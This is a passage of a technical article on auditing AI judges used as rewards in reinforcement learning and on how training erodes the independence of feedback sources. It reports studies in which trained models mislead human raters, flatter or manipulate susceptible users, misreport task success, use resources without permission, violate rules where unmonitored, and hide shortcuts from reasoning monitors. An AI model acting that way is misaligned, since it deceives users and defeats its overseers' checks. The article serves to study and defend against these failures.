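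| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |

The raw pass rate ranked the wrong model first, and the reused correction made the error much larger. The corrected 95% confidence interval ran from −49.3 to −19.4, so a developer would have been confident in the wrong ranking. The judge passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Using separate error rates for each model widened the interval to −63.5 to +52.8, which no longer supported the wrong ranking but was too wide to show which model was better.

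On the mathematics questions, Gemma was only 0.3 points ahead of the other model, and the difference in J was small enough to be chance. The reused correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. An audit that finds no significant change in the judge therefore doesn't prove that the old correction is still safe.

These were two finished models from different companies, and neither had trained against the judge. A policy may differ less between two audits than these models did from each other, but training also pushes it towards whatever the judge wrongly approves.

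### Prediction-powered inference

A developer with fresh gold labels has a simpler option than estimating sensitivity and specificity. They can measure how far the judge's average is from the gold average on the audited outputs, then adjust its average on all outputs by that amount. This is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023:

θ_PPI = (judge's average on all outputs) + (gold average − judge's average on audited outputs)

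Suppose the judge passes 81% of 10,000 outputs. In a random audit of 200, it passes 79.5% and the experts pass 59%. The estimated expert pass rate for all 10,000 is 81 + 59 − 79.5, or 60.5%. This is 1.5 points higher than the experts' pass rate in the audit because the judge passed a slightly smaller share of the audited outputs than of the full set.

This is unbiased however bad the judge is, but with a bad judge it can be less precise than the gold labels alone. A later version, PPI++, therefore gives the judge's evidence a weight λ:

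θ_PPI++ = gold average + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on audited outputs)

When the judge has scored a very large number of outputs, the best λ is the covariance of the gold and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores. If the two sets of scores are unrelated, λ is zero and the judge's scores don't affect the estimate. In the example, λ is about 0.55, which gives an estimate of 59.8%.

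*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of gold labels needed for a given precision falls by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the gold and cheap scores. For the judge in this example, that fraction is 47% before training and 19% afterwards. The following table shows the half-widths of 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points, calculated with the standard variance formulas for 200 randomly chosen gold labels. The Rogan-Gladen row uses error rates from the new labels.

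| Method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | ±5.8 | ±6.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±6.2 | ±14.0 |
| PPI++ | ±4.3 | ±6.1 |

When the labels are a fresh random sample, the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the judge and averaging the labels. Its main benefit is that a developer can reuse old error rates, but this is unsafe when the policy is being trained on the judge's feedback. PPI++ is the better choice here, although its advantage shrinks once the policy learns to sway the judge.

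PPI++ did relatively well in Fiedler's biology test. With the same number of labels as the reused correction, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8. Its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 narrowly excluded the true value.

The original case for PPI++ was that it always improves on gold labels alone, but that holds only for large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated what happens in small ones. The developer has to estimate λ from the same scarce labels, and errors in λ add noise. For normally distributed scores, PPI++ beats gold labels alone only if the correlation between gold and cheap scores is stronger than

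1/√(n − 2)

where *n* is the number of gold labels. With 200 labels the correlation has to exceed 0.07, which is easy. With 20 it has to exceed 0.24. A safer version called cross-fitting estimates λ on one half of the labels and applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves. It needs a correlation of at least 0.35 with 20 labels. These thresholds matter when a developer splits an audit into small groups, such as 20 labels for each type of task.

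Even when the cheap scores are worthless, cross-fitting with 20 labels has a variance only 11% higher than using gold labels alone. Overconfidence is the more serious danger. Without cross-fitting, the usual confidence interval is always narrower than the one from gold labels alone, even when the estimate is less accurate. Mani and colleagues tested this on data with predictions from AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Although the correlation was strong, at 0.81, the intervals with 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time.

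Developers often want to compare two versions of a policy. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapted PPI to this task and tested it on machine translation. Both systems translate the same texts, and the number of human labels saved depends on how strongly the difference between their automatic scores correlates with the difference between their human scores. A correlation of −0.6 saves as many labels as one of +0.6, about 36%, because the method estimates the direction of the correlation from the human labels. A judge that tends to prefer the worse answer can therefore still reduce the number of human labels an audit needs, although training on its scores would be harmful.

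### A trigger for action

The developer should decide before the audit what result would stop the training run. Otherwise they may be tempted to explain away a bad result, especially if other scores look good, as they did when OpenAI launched its flattering version of GPT-4o.

Specificity, the obvious number to watch, becomes harder to measure as the policy improves because it can only be estimated from bad outputs. If 77% of outputs are good, 200 random audits include about 46 bad ones, and an estimated specificity of 0.70 has a margin of error of ±0.13. If 95% are good, the same 200 audits include only about 10 bad ones.

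Auditing only the outputs that the judge passes is often more efficient. In the example, 8.7% of passed outputs are bad before training and 29.6% afterwards, so experts who check 100 passed outputs should find about 9 bad ones at first and 30 later. A rule that stops the run when they find 16 or more bad outputs would almost certainly detect the change. When nothing has changed, the rule gives a false alarm in 1.2% of audits. Over 50 audits, however, the chance of at least one false alarm is 45%, so the first step after an alarm should be to check a second, larger sample.

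A developer who cares more about overall quality can set the trigger on the estimate itself. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 77% to 67%, using the usual 5% significance level and treating the earlier figure as exact. Chen and colleagues' formulas give a requirement of about 140 gold labels without the judge, or 74 with PPI++ if the judge is as informative as before training. If the squared correlation has fallen to 0.19, PPI++ needs about 113. A developer who plans with the old correlation will therefore collect too few labels if the policy has learned to sway the judge.

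Once an audit confirms the problem, the developer has to fix or replace the judge and probably return to a version of the policy from before the problem began. Updating the correction is not enough, because the Rogan-Gladen formula corrects the average that the developer reads, while the policy still receives the judge's flawed verdict on each output. Applying the formula to each reward wouldn't help under GRPO either. The formula subtracts one constant and divides by another, and GRPO's normalisation cancels both, so every advantage stays the same.

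If the judge's J is low or its error rates differ between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking whichever estimator gives the most welcome answer. He also recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, and stating which model's outputs the labels came from.

### Costs, and what agreement predicts

Audits are affordable because they cover few outputs. The $133.20 price mentioned earlier for grading 1,000 medical answers was for Claude Opus 4.6 in its careful "golden" mode. Plesner and colleagues list a price of $0.45 for Gemma 4 26B, a cheap open-weight judge. Most of the gap came from the price per token, though Claude also graded one criterion at a time and used about four times as many tokens. At these prices, grading all 96,000 responses from a 100-step training run would cost about $12,800 with Claude and $43 with Gemma, while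 an audit of 1,500 responses would cost about $200 with Claude. Human labels are far more expensive. At the maximum of $9 that Wen and colleagues paid for judging a program, 1,500 labels would cost $13,500, and those raters had a time limit that a gold standard shouldn't have.

A natural use for audit results is to choose the judge that best matches the gold labels and train with it. Plesner and colleagues tested whether this works. They trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with a range of cheap judges as the reward, then had the three golden judges score the trained policies. These are some of the results for the 8-billion-parameter model on difficult medical tasks:

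| Judge used for training | Verdicts matching the golden judges | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 |
| No training | – | 0.16 |

A judge's agreement with the golden judges only partly predicted how good the trained policy would be. The judge with the lowest agreement led to a poor policy, and the one with the highest led to one of the best. But Qwen3 Next 80B matched the golden judges far less often than GPT oss 20B and produced an equally good policy. Qwen3 8B matched them on 77% of verdicts, yet training with it left the policy worse than no training. Plesner and colleagues couldn't establish why. The judge and the policy were the same model in that run, but smaller policies trained with this judge also failed.

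This is partly because agreement and training depend on different things. The agreement figure counts every criterion equally, while the reward gives some criteria more weight. GRPO also uses only the differences between responses to the same prompt. If a strict judge wrongly rejects one criterion for all eight responses in a group, its agreement falls by eight verdicts but the ranking of the responses stays the same. A judge whose only mistake favours the most flattering response has better agreement but does more harm. Averages over a fixed set of responses can't distinguish these two kinds of error, and they miss exploits the policy discovers later.

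Some of the differences in the table may be due to chance, because the researchers didn't repeat each run with different random seeds. They also didn't test specifically for reward hacking. The same golden judges measured both agreement and the final scores, so any bias they share with the cheap judges would make both the cheap judges and the trained policies look better than they are.

### When experts disagree

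Gold labels are weakest on tasks where experts disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. For each prompt, four researchers independently scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion didn't improve the overall figure, but when researchers reported strong confidence afterwards, researchers from the other pair agreed with them 68% of the time. The final benchmark kept only confident judgements where the scores differed by at least two points, leaving 92 pairs of proposals with estimated agreement of 77%. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. The best AI model, Claude Fable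 5, matched the labels 60% of the time.

The accuracy of such labels can be estimated from agreement rates with the earlier formula. If each pair has a right answer and two equally skilled experts err independently, 53% agreement means that each expert is right 62% of the time. Agreement of 68% means that each is right 80% of the time, and agreement of 77% means 87%. If the experts share mistakes, their true accuracy would be lower.

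Errors in the gold labels also distort the audit. Suppose half the outputs are good and the gold labels are right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the judge's. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 would appear to have a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.57, which lowers its J from 0.65 to an apparent 0.39. A developer might wrongly conclude that the policy has influenced the judge. Comparing two audits is safer than relying on one, provided the labellers' error rate stays the same.

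More time and care might prevent disagreements caused by misreading a proposal, but they wouldn't settle what makes research important. Baig and colleagues classified the causes of disagreement from recordings of the discussions. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about what an experiment would find, and 21% from different views on how to weigh a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, an online forum, objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, too little for a considered opinion. That figure matches the published schedule of 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals.

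Keeping only high-confidence labels makes a cleaner benchmark but a worse audit. In the *TASTE* data, fewer than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion involved strong confidence. A developer who discarded the rest would learn how the cheap judge performs only on easy cases, and the audit would miss a policy that wrote answers too confusing for experts to assess.

It is better to keep disputed outputs in the sample and report them separately. If experts call 110 of 200 outputs good and 60 bad and can't agree on the other 30, between 55% and 70% of the sample is good, as long as the agreed labels are right. If the disputed share grows during training, the developer should find out what has changed in the outputs before trusting any corrected score.

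## What training pressure does to the sources' independence

Calibration goes out of date because training changes how often a source is wrong. Training can also change how often two sources are wrong together, so a correlation measured before a run may not hold after it. When both sources count towards the reward, an output that fools only one loses some or all of its reward. Training therefore favours outputs that satisfy both, either because they are good or because they exploit a shared weakness.

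### How selection creates correlation

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 outputs, half of them good. Sources A and B pass every good output, and each also passes 20% of the bad ones, independently of the other. Of the 500 bad outputs, both sources pass 20, only A passes 80, only B passes 80, and both reject 320.

If the developer trains with a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy under that penalty gives each output *y* a probability proportional to

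(original probability of y) × e^(R(y)/β)

If β is about 0.43, an output with a reward of 1 becomes ten times as likely relative to an output with a reward of 0. The result depends on which sources the developer counts and how it combines them.

| Reward | Share of all outputs that are bad | Bad outputs that A passes | Share of those that B rejects | Correlation between errors on bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
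| Before training | 50% | 20% | 80% | 0 |
| A alone | 22% | 71% | 80% | 0 |
| Average of A and B | 17% | 44% | 56% | 0 |
| 1 only if both pass | 12% | 41% | 29% | 0.51 |

Requiring an output to pass both sources leaves the fewest bad outputs, but it badly weakens the cross-check. The 20 bad outputs that both sources passed gain the full factor of ten, while the 160 that only one source passed gain nothing. On bad outputs, two sources that began fully independent now have an effective number of about 1.3.

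Averaging the scores does less damage, but training makes B more lenient towards bad outputs too, so B catches 56% of A's mistakes instead of 80%. A developer who monitored only the correlation would miss this, because the correlation stays at zero.

B keeps its full value as a check only in the second row, where it has no part in the reward, and only if the sources start out independent. Suppose instead that 60 of the 500 bad outputs fool both sources at the start, 40 fool only A and 40 fool only B, which gives a correlation of 0.5. Training on A alone then raises the share of bad outputs that B passes from 20% to 46%.

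Evolutionary biologists describe this effect with the Price equation. If *z* records whether an output has some trait and *w* is the factor by which selection multiplies its frequency, the average level of the trait changes by

Cov(z, w) / (average of w)

Here the trait is fooling B, and *w* depends only on A. The trait spreads if outputs that fool A also tend to fool B. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to GRPO. In runs with a small artificial policy, the researchers kept the reward the same and varied only how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with quality. Traits became more common when they correlated positively with the reward and less common when they correlated negatively, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait that no output displayed could not change.

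That last result is only partly reassuring. Reweighting a fixed list of outputs can't produce a new exploit, but a language model's updates also change what it writes next, so a shared exploit too rare to appear in an early audit can still become common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could eventually let developers see such a change as it happens.

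### Raters outside the training loop

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether a policy could learn to mislead people whose ratings it had never received. They recruited 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge answers about long passages, and 10 computer science and electronic engineering students to judge programs. Each group assessed answers that the policy gave to 250 questions before and after training. Raters did not know which version they were judging, and nobody saw the same question twice.

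For the passages, the researchers trained two policies. One used a reward model that imitated earlier human judgements of such arguments, and the other used a general reward model built on users' preferences between chatbots. The programming policy had to pass the two simplest tests. The table shows how the raters' verdicts changed. The last column covers only questions both versions of the policy got wrong.

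| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The researchers knew this because they had gold labels. Several people without a time limit had determined the correct answers to questions about the passages, and each programming problem came with an average of 34 tests. If the researchers had seen only the raters' approval, they would have concluded that training had worked.

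The raters did not become careless. They used the full three minutes on each passage question both before and after the policy was trained, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds, compared with 540). The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. When Wen and colleagues used the gold labels as the reward instead, correctness improved and the policy's wrong answers misled people far less often.

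The programs show how an exploit can carry over from one source to another. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all three to five of a rater's tests, although those tests were not used in training. The policy had learned to satisfy simple tests in general, and people write simple tests under time pressure. The trained policy's code was also harder to read, which made raters depend on tests even more.

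A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, also failed as a detector, doing little better than chance on the trained policies. The researchers had adapted it from a method that detected deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly.

### How much the 2024 result still supports

These figures need a large caveat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut each story to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average story's length. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, without any of the story.

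A policy in this position can't learn to be right, and its reward model can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so the policy can only increase its reward by sounding convincing. The trained policies that Chandna and colleagues reproduced chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repaired the setup for the general reward model, using Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2 so that the full stories would fit. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the missing text and also on the model or the other changes.

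The problem was milder in the programming task. Training cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have rewarded dense code that people find hard to check.

Wen and colleagues' first author replied that limited information was part of the design, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help and that the paper never mentions the restriction. The critics' argument is stronger, but their evidence is also partial. They tested one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study, so nobody has measured how often the repaired policy misleads raters. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' ratings, a description that fits the GPT-4o update.

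The 2024 figures are poor evidence of how often ordinary training misleads people, but better evidence of when a source not used in the reward fails along with one that is. The reward model could not compare the argument with the story, and hurried raters could do so only partly. Once the reward model could see the story, honest answers became the easiest way to earn reward, and the policy learned to give them.

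### An AI judge as a filter

Williams and colleagues tested the effect of adding a second source of feedback to training. Besides the booking task, their simulated users asked for personal advice, help with a decision or political opinions. Some of these users rewarded responses that served them badly. To counter this, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to screen the conversations and discard any it classified as harmful, even if the user had rated them highly.

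One version of the filter used a judge with general instructions, another gave the judge a written set of principles, and a third had the judge score harm from 1 to 5 and discarded any conversation above 2. In a fourth version, the policy trained on the discarded conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and combining the best features of different versions added little benefit.

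In the booking task, for example, the policy trained with a filter stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the judge to recognise as a problem. Users may also never realise that anything went wrong, whereas they would have discovered a false booking claim when they found they had no ticket.

In two of the other tasks, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the policy still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. In those conversations, users consistently rewarded slightly worse behaviour more than slightly better behaviour, and that difference was enough to train the policy.

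GPT-4o-mini also provided most of the study's measurements of harm. Any harmful behaviour it missed when filtering could therefore be missing from the results too, so the filters may have worked less well than the figures suggest.

Adding conventional safety data was even less effective. When such data made up as much as 75% of the training mix, harmful behaviour in the advice task declined only a little, yet the policy scored better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were independent of the users' ratings, but they missed the harmful behaviour because it occurred only in response to particular cues that the test prompts did not contain. When 2% of users were susceptible, the policy's test scores were indistinguishable from the original model's. A large enough random audit of the training conversations would have included some of these users.

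### Incentives to avoid detection

Work from late 2026 sets out the underlying incentive more generally. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If the violation brings an extra reward *g*, the monitor catches it with probability *d* and the penalty is *L*, then breaking the rule pays whenever

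g > d × L

If a violation brings an extra reward of 1 and a penalty of 4 when caught, violations raise the average reward only if the monitor catches fewer than a quarter of them. If it catches half of the policy's initial violations, they lower the average reward, and training suppresses them. But if the policy also produces a variant that the monitor catches only 10% of the time, that variant gets 0.6 more reward on average than obeying the rule, and training makes it more common. The monitor's overall catch rate then falls even though the monitor hasn't changed. This is why Baum argues that more training can make a system less safe. He thinks a better monitor helps but leaves the incentive in place.

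A heavier penalty lowers the threshold, though it can't deter a violation that the monitor never catches. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) compares a policy that always follows the rules with one that follows them only where someone would notice a violation. The two policies behave the same wherever someone is watching closely. Elsewhere, only the second collects the extra reward, so repeated training favours it. The paper acknowledges an opposing effect, which is that always obeying is simpler to learn because the model doesn't have to work out whether anyone would notice. Neither this argument nor Baum's shows how strong the effect is in a real training run.

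*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) provides some experimental evidence. In one task, agents had to make repairs, and their reward was based on their reports. Training pushed the reported score almost to its maximum while progress on the repairs declined. A check on the state of the repairs, which did not count toward the reward, revealed the gap.

In another task, the reward came from verified work, and training increased the amount of work agents actually did. But part of the increase came from using resources they had no permission to use. A second check on the work itself would have agreed with the first, and both would have been right. Only a source that examined how the agents did the work could have found the problem.

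### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can use this text to check the answer. If a program passes its tests but the model's reasoning describes a plan to fool them, the developer has found an influenced source. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered this reasoning too.

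Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

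If those features are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number disclosed in the reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, and the number not disclosed rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the problem was getting worse.

In a similar run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That comparison is the best evidence that the penalty caused the difference, although it involves only two runs. The run was also small, and no production model came from it. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

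Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not fully protect it. Williams and colleagues trained their policies without written reasoning, then asked for it afterwards. That reasoning almost always justified the harmful responses as good for the user, even when this required misreading the conversation. Baum's analysis also finds that rewards can favour such motivated reasoning without scoring it. A direct penalty seems to make a model omit the incriminating words, while indirect pressure can make its stated reasoning less truthful, and a developer who searches only for confessions would miss both effects.

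### Held-out sources

The obvious response is to keep at least one source out of the reward. Its scores then never affect an update, so training does not directly select for outputs that exploit its weaknesses. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, MacDermott (2025) argues that holding a source out differs in kind from training on it, and illustrates the difference with a simple calculation.

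Suppose that only 10% of a developer's ideas for training a model produce one with the intended aims. A test passes 90% of these sound models and fails 90% of the unsound ones, but a small change to an unsound model would let it pass. If the developer adds the test to the training objective, unsound models will probably acquire that change. Nearly every model would then pass, so the chance that a passing model is sound would be only about 10%.

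If the developer instead trains without the test, discards any model that fails it and starts again with another idea, the odds after a pass are

(10 × 0.9) : (90 × 0.1) = 9 : 9

so the chance that the model is sound is 50%. Only 18% of models pass, so the developer should expect to train between five and six of them. That is the price of keeping the test informative.

MacDermott also suggests combining several independent detectors. With two, the chance that a model passing both is sound would rise to 90%, but only to 63% if the detectors' errors had a correlation of 0.5 for both sound and unsound models. He accepts that the method achieves little when sound models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are sound and a sound model is only twice as likely to pass as an unsound one, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being sound.

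The argument depends on each new attempt being a fresh draw. In practice, developers adjust their existing attempt after seeing its scores, which gradually makes the held-out source part of the training process. If a developer makes ten slightly different versions of a recipe that never works, and each has a 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes, and the developer would probably release it. Choosing the highest score instead of accepting any pass adds more pressure, as does using earlier scores to decide what to try next. MacDermott expects much less overfitting from this than from direct training, because a few dozen decisions carry far less information about a source than millions of graded outputs do.

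Another commenter objected that several of a developer's ideas may work or fail for the same reason. If so, ten failures should lower confidence in an eleventh model that passes. MacDermott agreed that testing helps only if some ideas work and others don't.

Holding a source back also prevents the policy from learning from it. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others when held back, and that what a developer leaves out of training determines what they can still measure. The first table in this section shows the same trade-off. Adding B to the reward reduced the share of bad outputs from 22% to between 12% and 17%, but B then caught far fewer of A's mistakes. A sensible division would be to train on a source that has few exploitable weaknesses, as a thorough test suite does, and hold back a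 source whose errors have little in common with those of the first. *SeekJudge* used its rule-based check as a held-back source of this kind.

### Decoupled approval

A held-out source provides no training signal. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* describes a way to learn from a source that the agent can influence. At each step, the algorithm samples two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, and a supervisor gives feedback on the other, called the query. The feedback makes only the query more or less likely.

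Suppose an agent can either do useful work, which deserves a score of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next feedback it receives. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, pressing the button earns 10 and working earns 1. With decoupled approval, pressing the button still adds 10, but the feedback query may be about either action, whichever one the agent takes. If the agent presses the button half the time, the average feedback is 6 for queries about working and 5 for queries about the button, so working keeps its true lead of 1.

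The proof generalises this. Let δ(k) be the true approval for query *k* and let *c* be the amount by which the executed action has shifted the feedback. The expected update is proportional to

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)]

The separation on the right is possible because the query and the executed action are independent. The average of ∇ log π(k) is always zero because a policy's probabilities add up to 1, so the last term disappears. This leaves the update the agent would have received from untampered feedback. In experiments in a simulated 3D world, ordinary agents learned to tamper with their feedback, while decoupled agents avoided it and still did the task well.

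The guarantee holds only if tampering shifts the feedback by the same amount for every query. This condition fits an agent that edits a shared score file or, more loosely, an assistant that gradually makes its user easier to please. It doesn't fit flattery, because a flattering response raises only its own score, so sampling it separately makes no difference. The method also needs a supervisor who can foresee an action's long-term consequences, because the agent optimises only immediate approval.

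Selecting between models can bring back the original problem. In the button example, a policy that presses the button 90% of the time averages 9.1 in approval, and one that presses it 10% of the time averages 1.9. Each update within a run is sound, but a developer who compares finished policies by average approval will choose the one that tampers most. To avoid this, the developer would need to score both policies' actions through a channel that neither policy can affect.

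### Delayed outcomes

Williams and colleagues list short-sightedness among the reasons users reward bad responses, since users rate a response immediately but the harm may appear weeks later. An obvious remedy is to wait and check the outcome. For example, an airline's records show whether a booking exists, and persuasive wording in the conversation can't alter them. A developer could compare these records with the users' earlier ratings and count how many users gave a good rating but had no booking.

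Delay makes the evidence harder to use. If outcomes take a month to arrive and a training run lasts a week, the first results describe a policy that the developer has already replaced. Many conversations have no recorded outcome, and the recorded outcomes also depend on other events, so a user who takes bad advice may still get a good result. The policy that learned to talk people out of booking would also do well on a check that counted only false claims of success, so the developer would have to track the people who never booked.

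An outcome stays free of a policy's influence only if the policy cannot gain by changing it. Suppose a developer keeps whichever model brings the most users back after 30 days. Useful models will do well, but so will a model that makes people dependent on it, like the assistant with the addictive games in Kumar and colleagues' example. Repeating this choice over several releases selects for both usefulness and dependence, and training directly on distant outcomes could select for them more strongly. Williams and colleagues trained models over up to ten conversational steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation over longer periods to become more effective as the methods improve.

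### Fresh raters

Bringing in new raters prevents the policy from using what it has learned about particular people. Williams and colleagues note that a policy usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its output, whereas a user reveals a great deal in conversation. The policy can therefore adapt to the user's individual weaknesses, but with the annotator it can use only what works on people in general. Annotators lose this advantage if they hold the conversations themselves, because the policy can then adapt to them too.

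A rotating panel would therefore have helped with the 2% of users whom the policy singled out, because an ordinary annotator reading those conversations would probably have objected. It would not have helped in the study by Wen and colleagues, where all the raters were already new to the policy. Most people in a hurry test programs in similar ways, so replacing one rater with another doesn't remove the errors they share. To reduce those errors, the developer has to change the conditions raters work under, for instance by giving them more time, the full source text or a larger set of tests.

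New raters can also become a less independent check, even if developers never use the same person twice. If developers show each new version to 100 strangers and keep the one with the highest approval, the preferences that most strangers share will influence every decision. After enough rounds, the surviving version will suit hurried strangers particularly well. Checking a few of the approved outputs against gold labels in each round would show whether the versions were also becoming more accurate.
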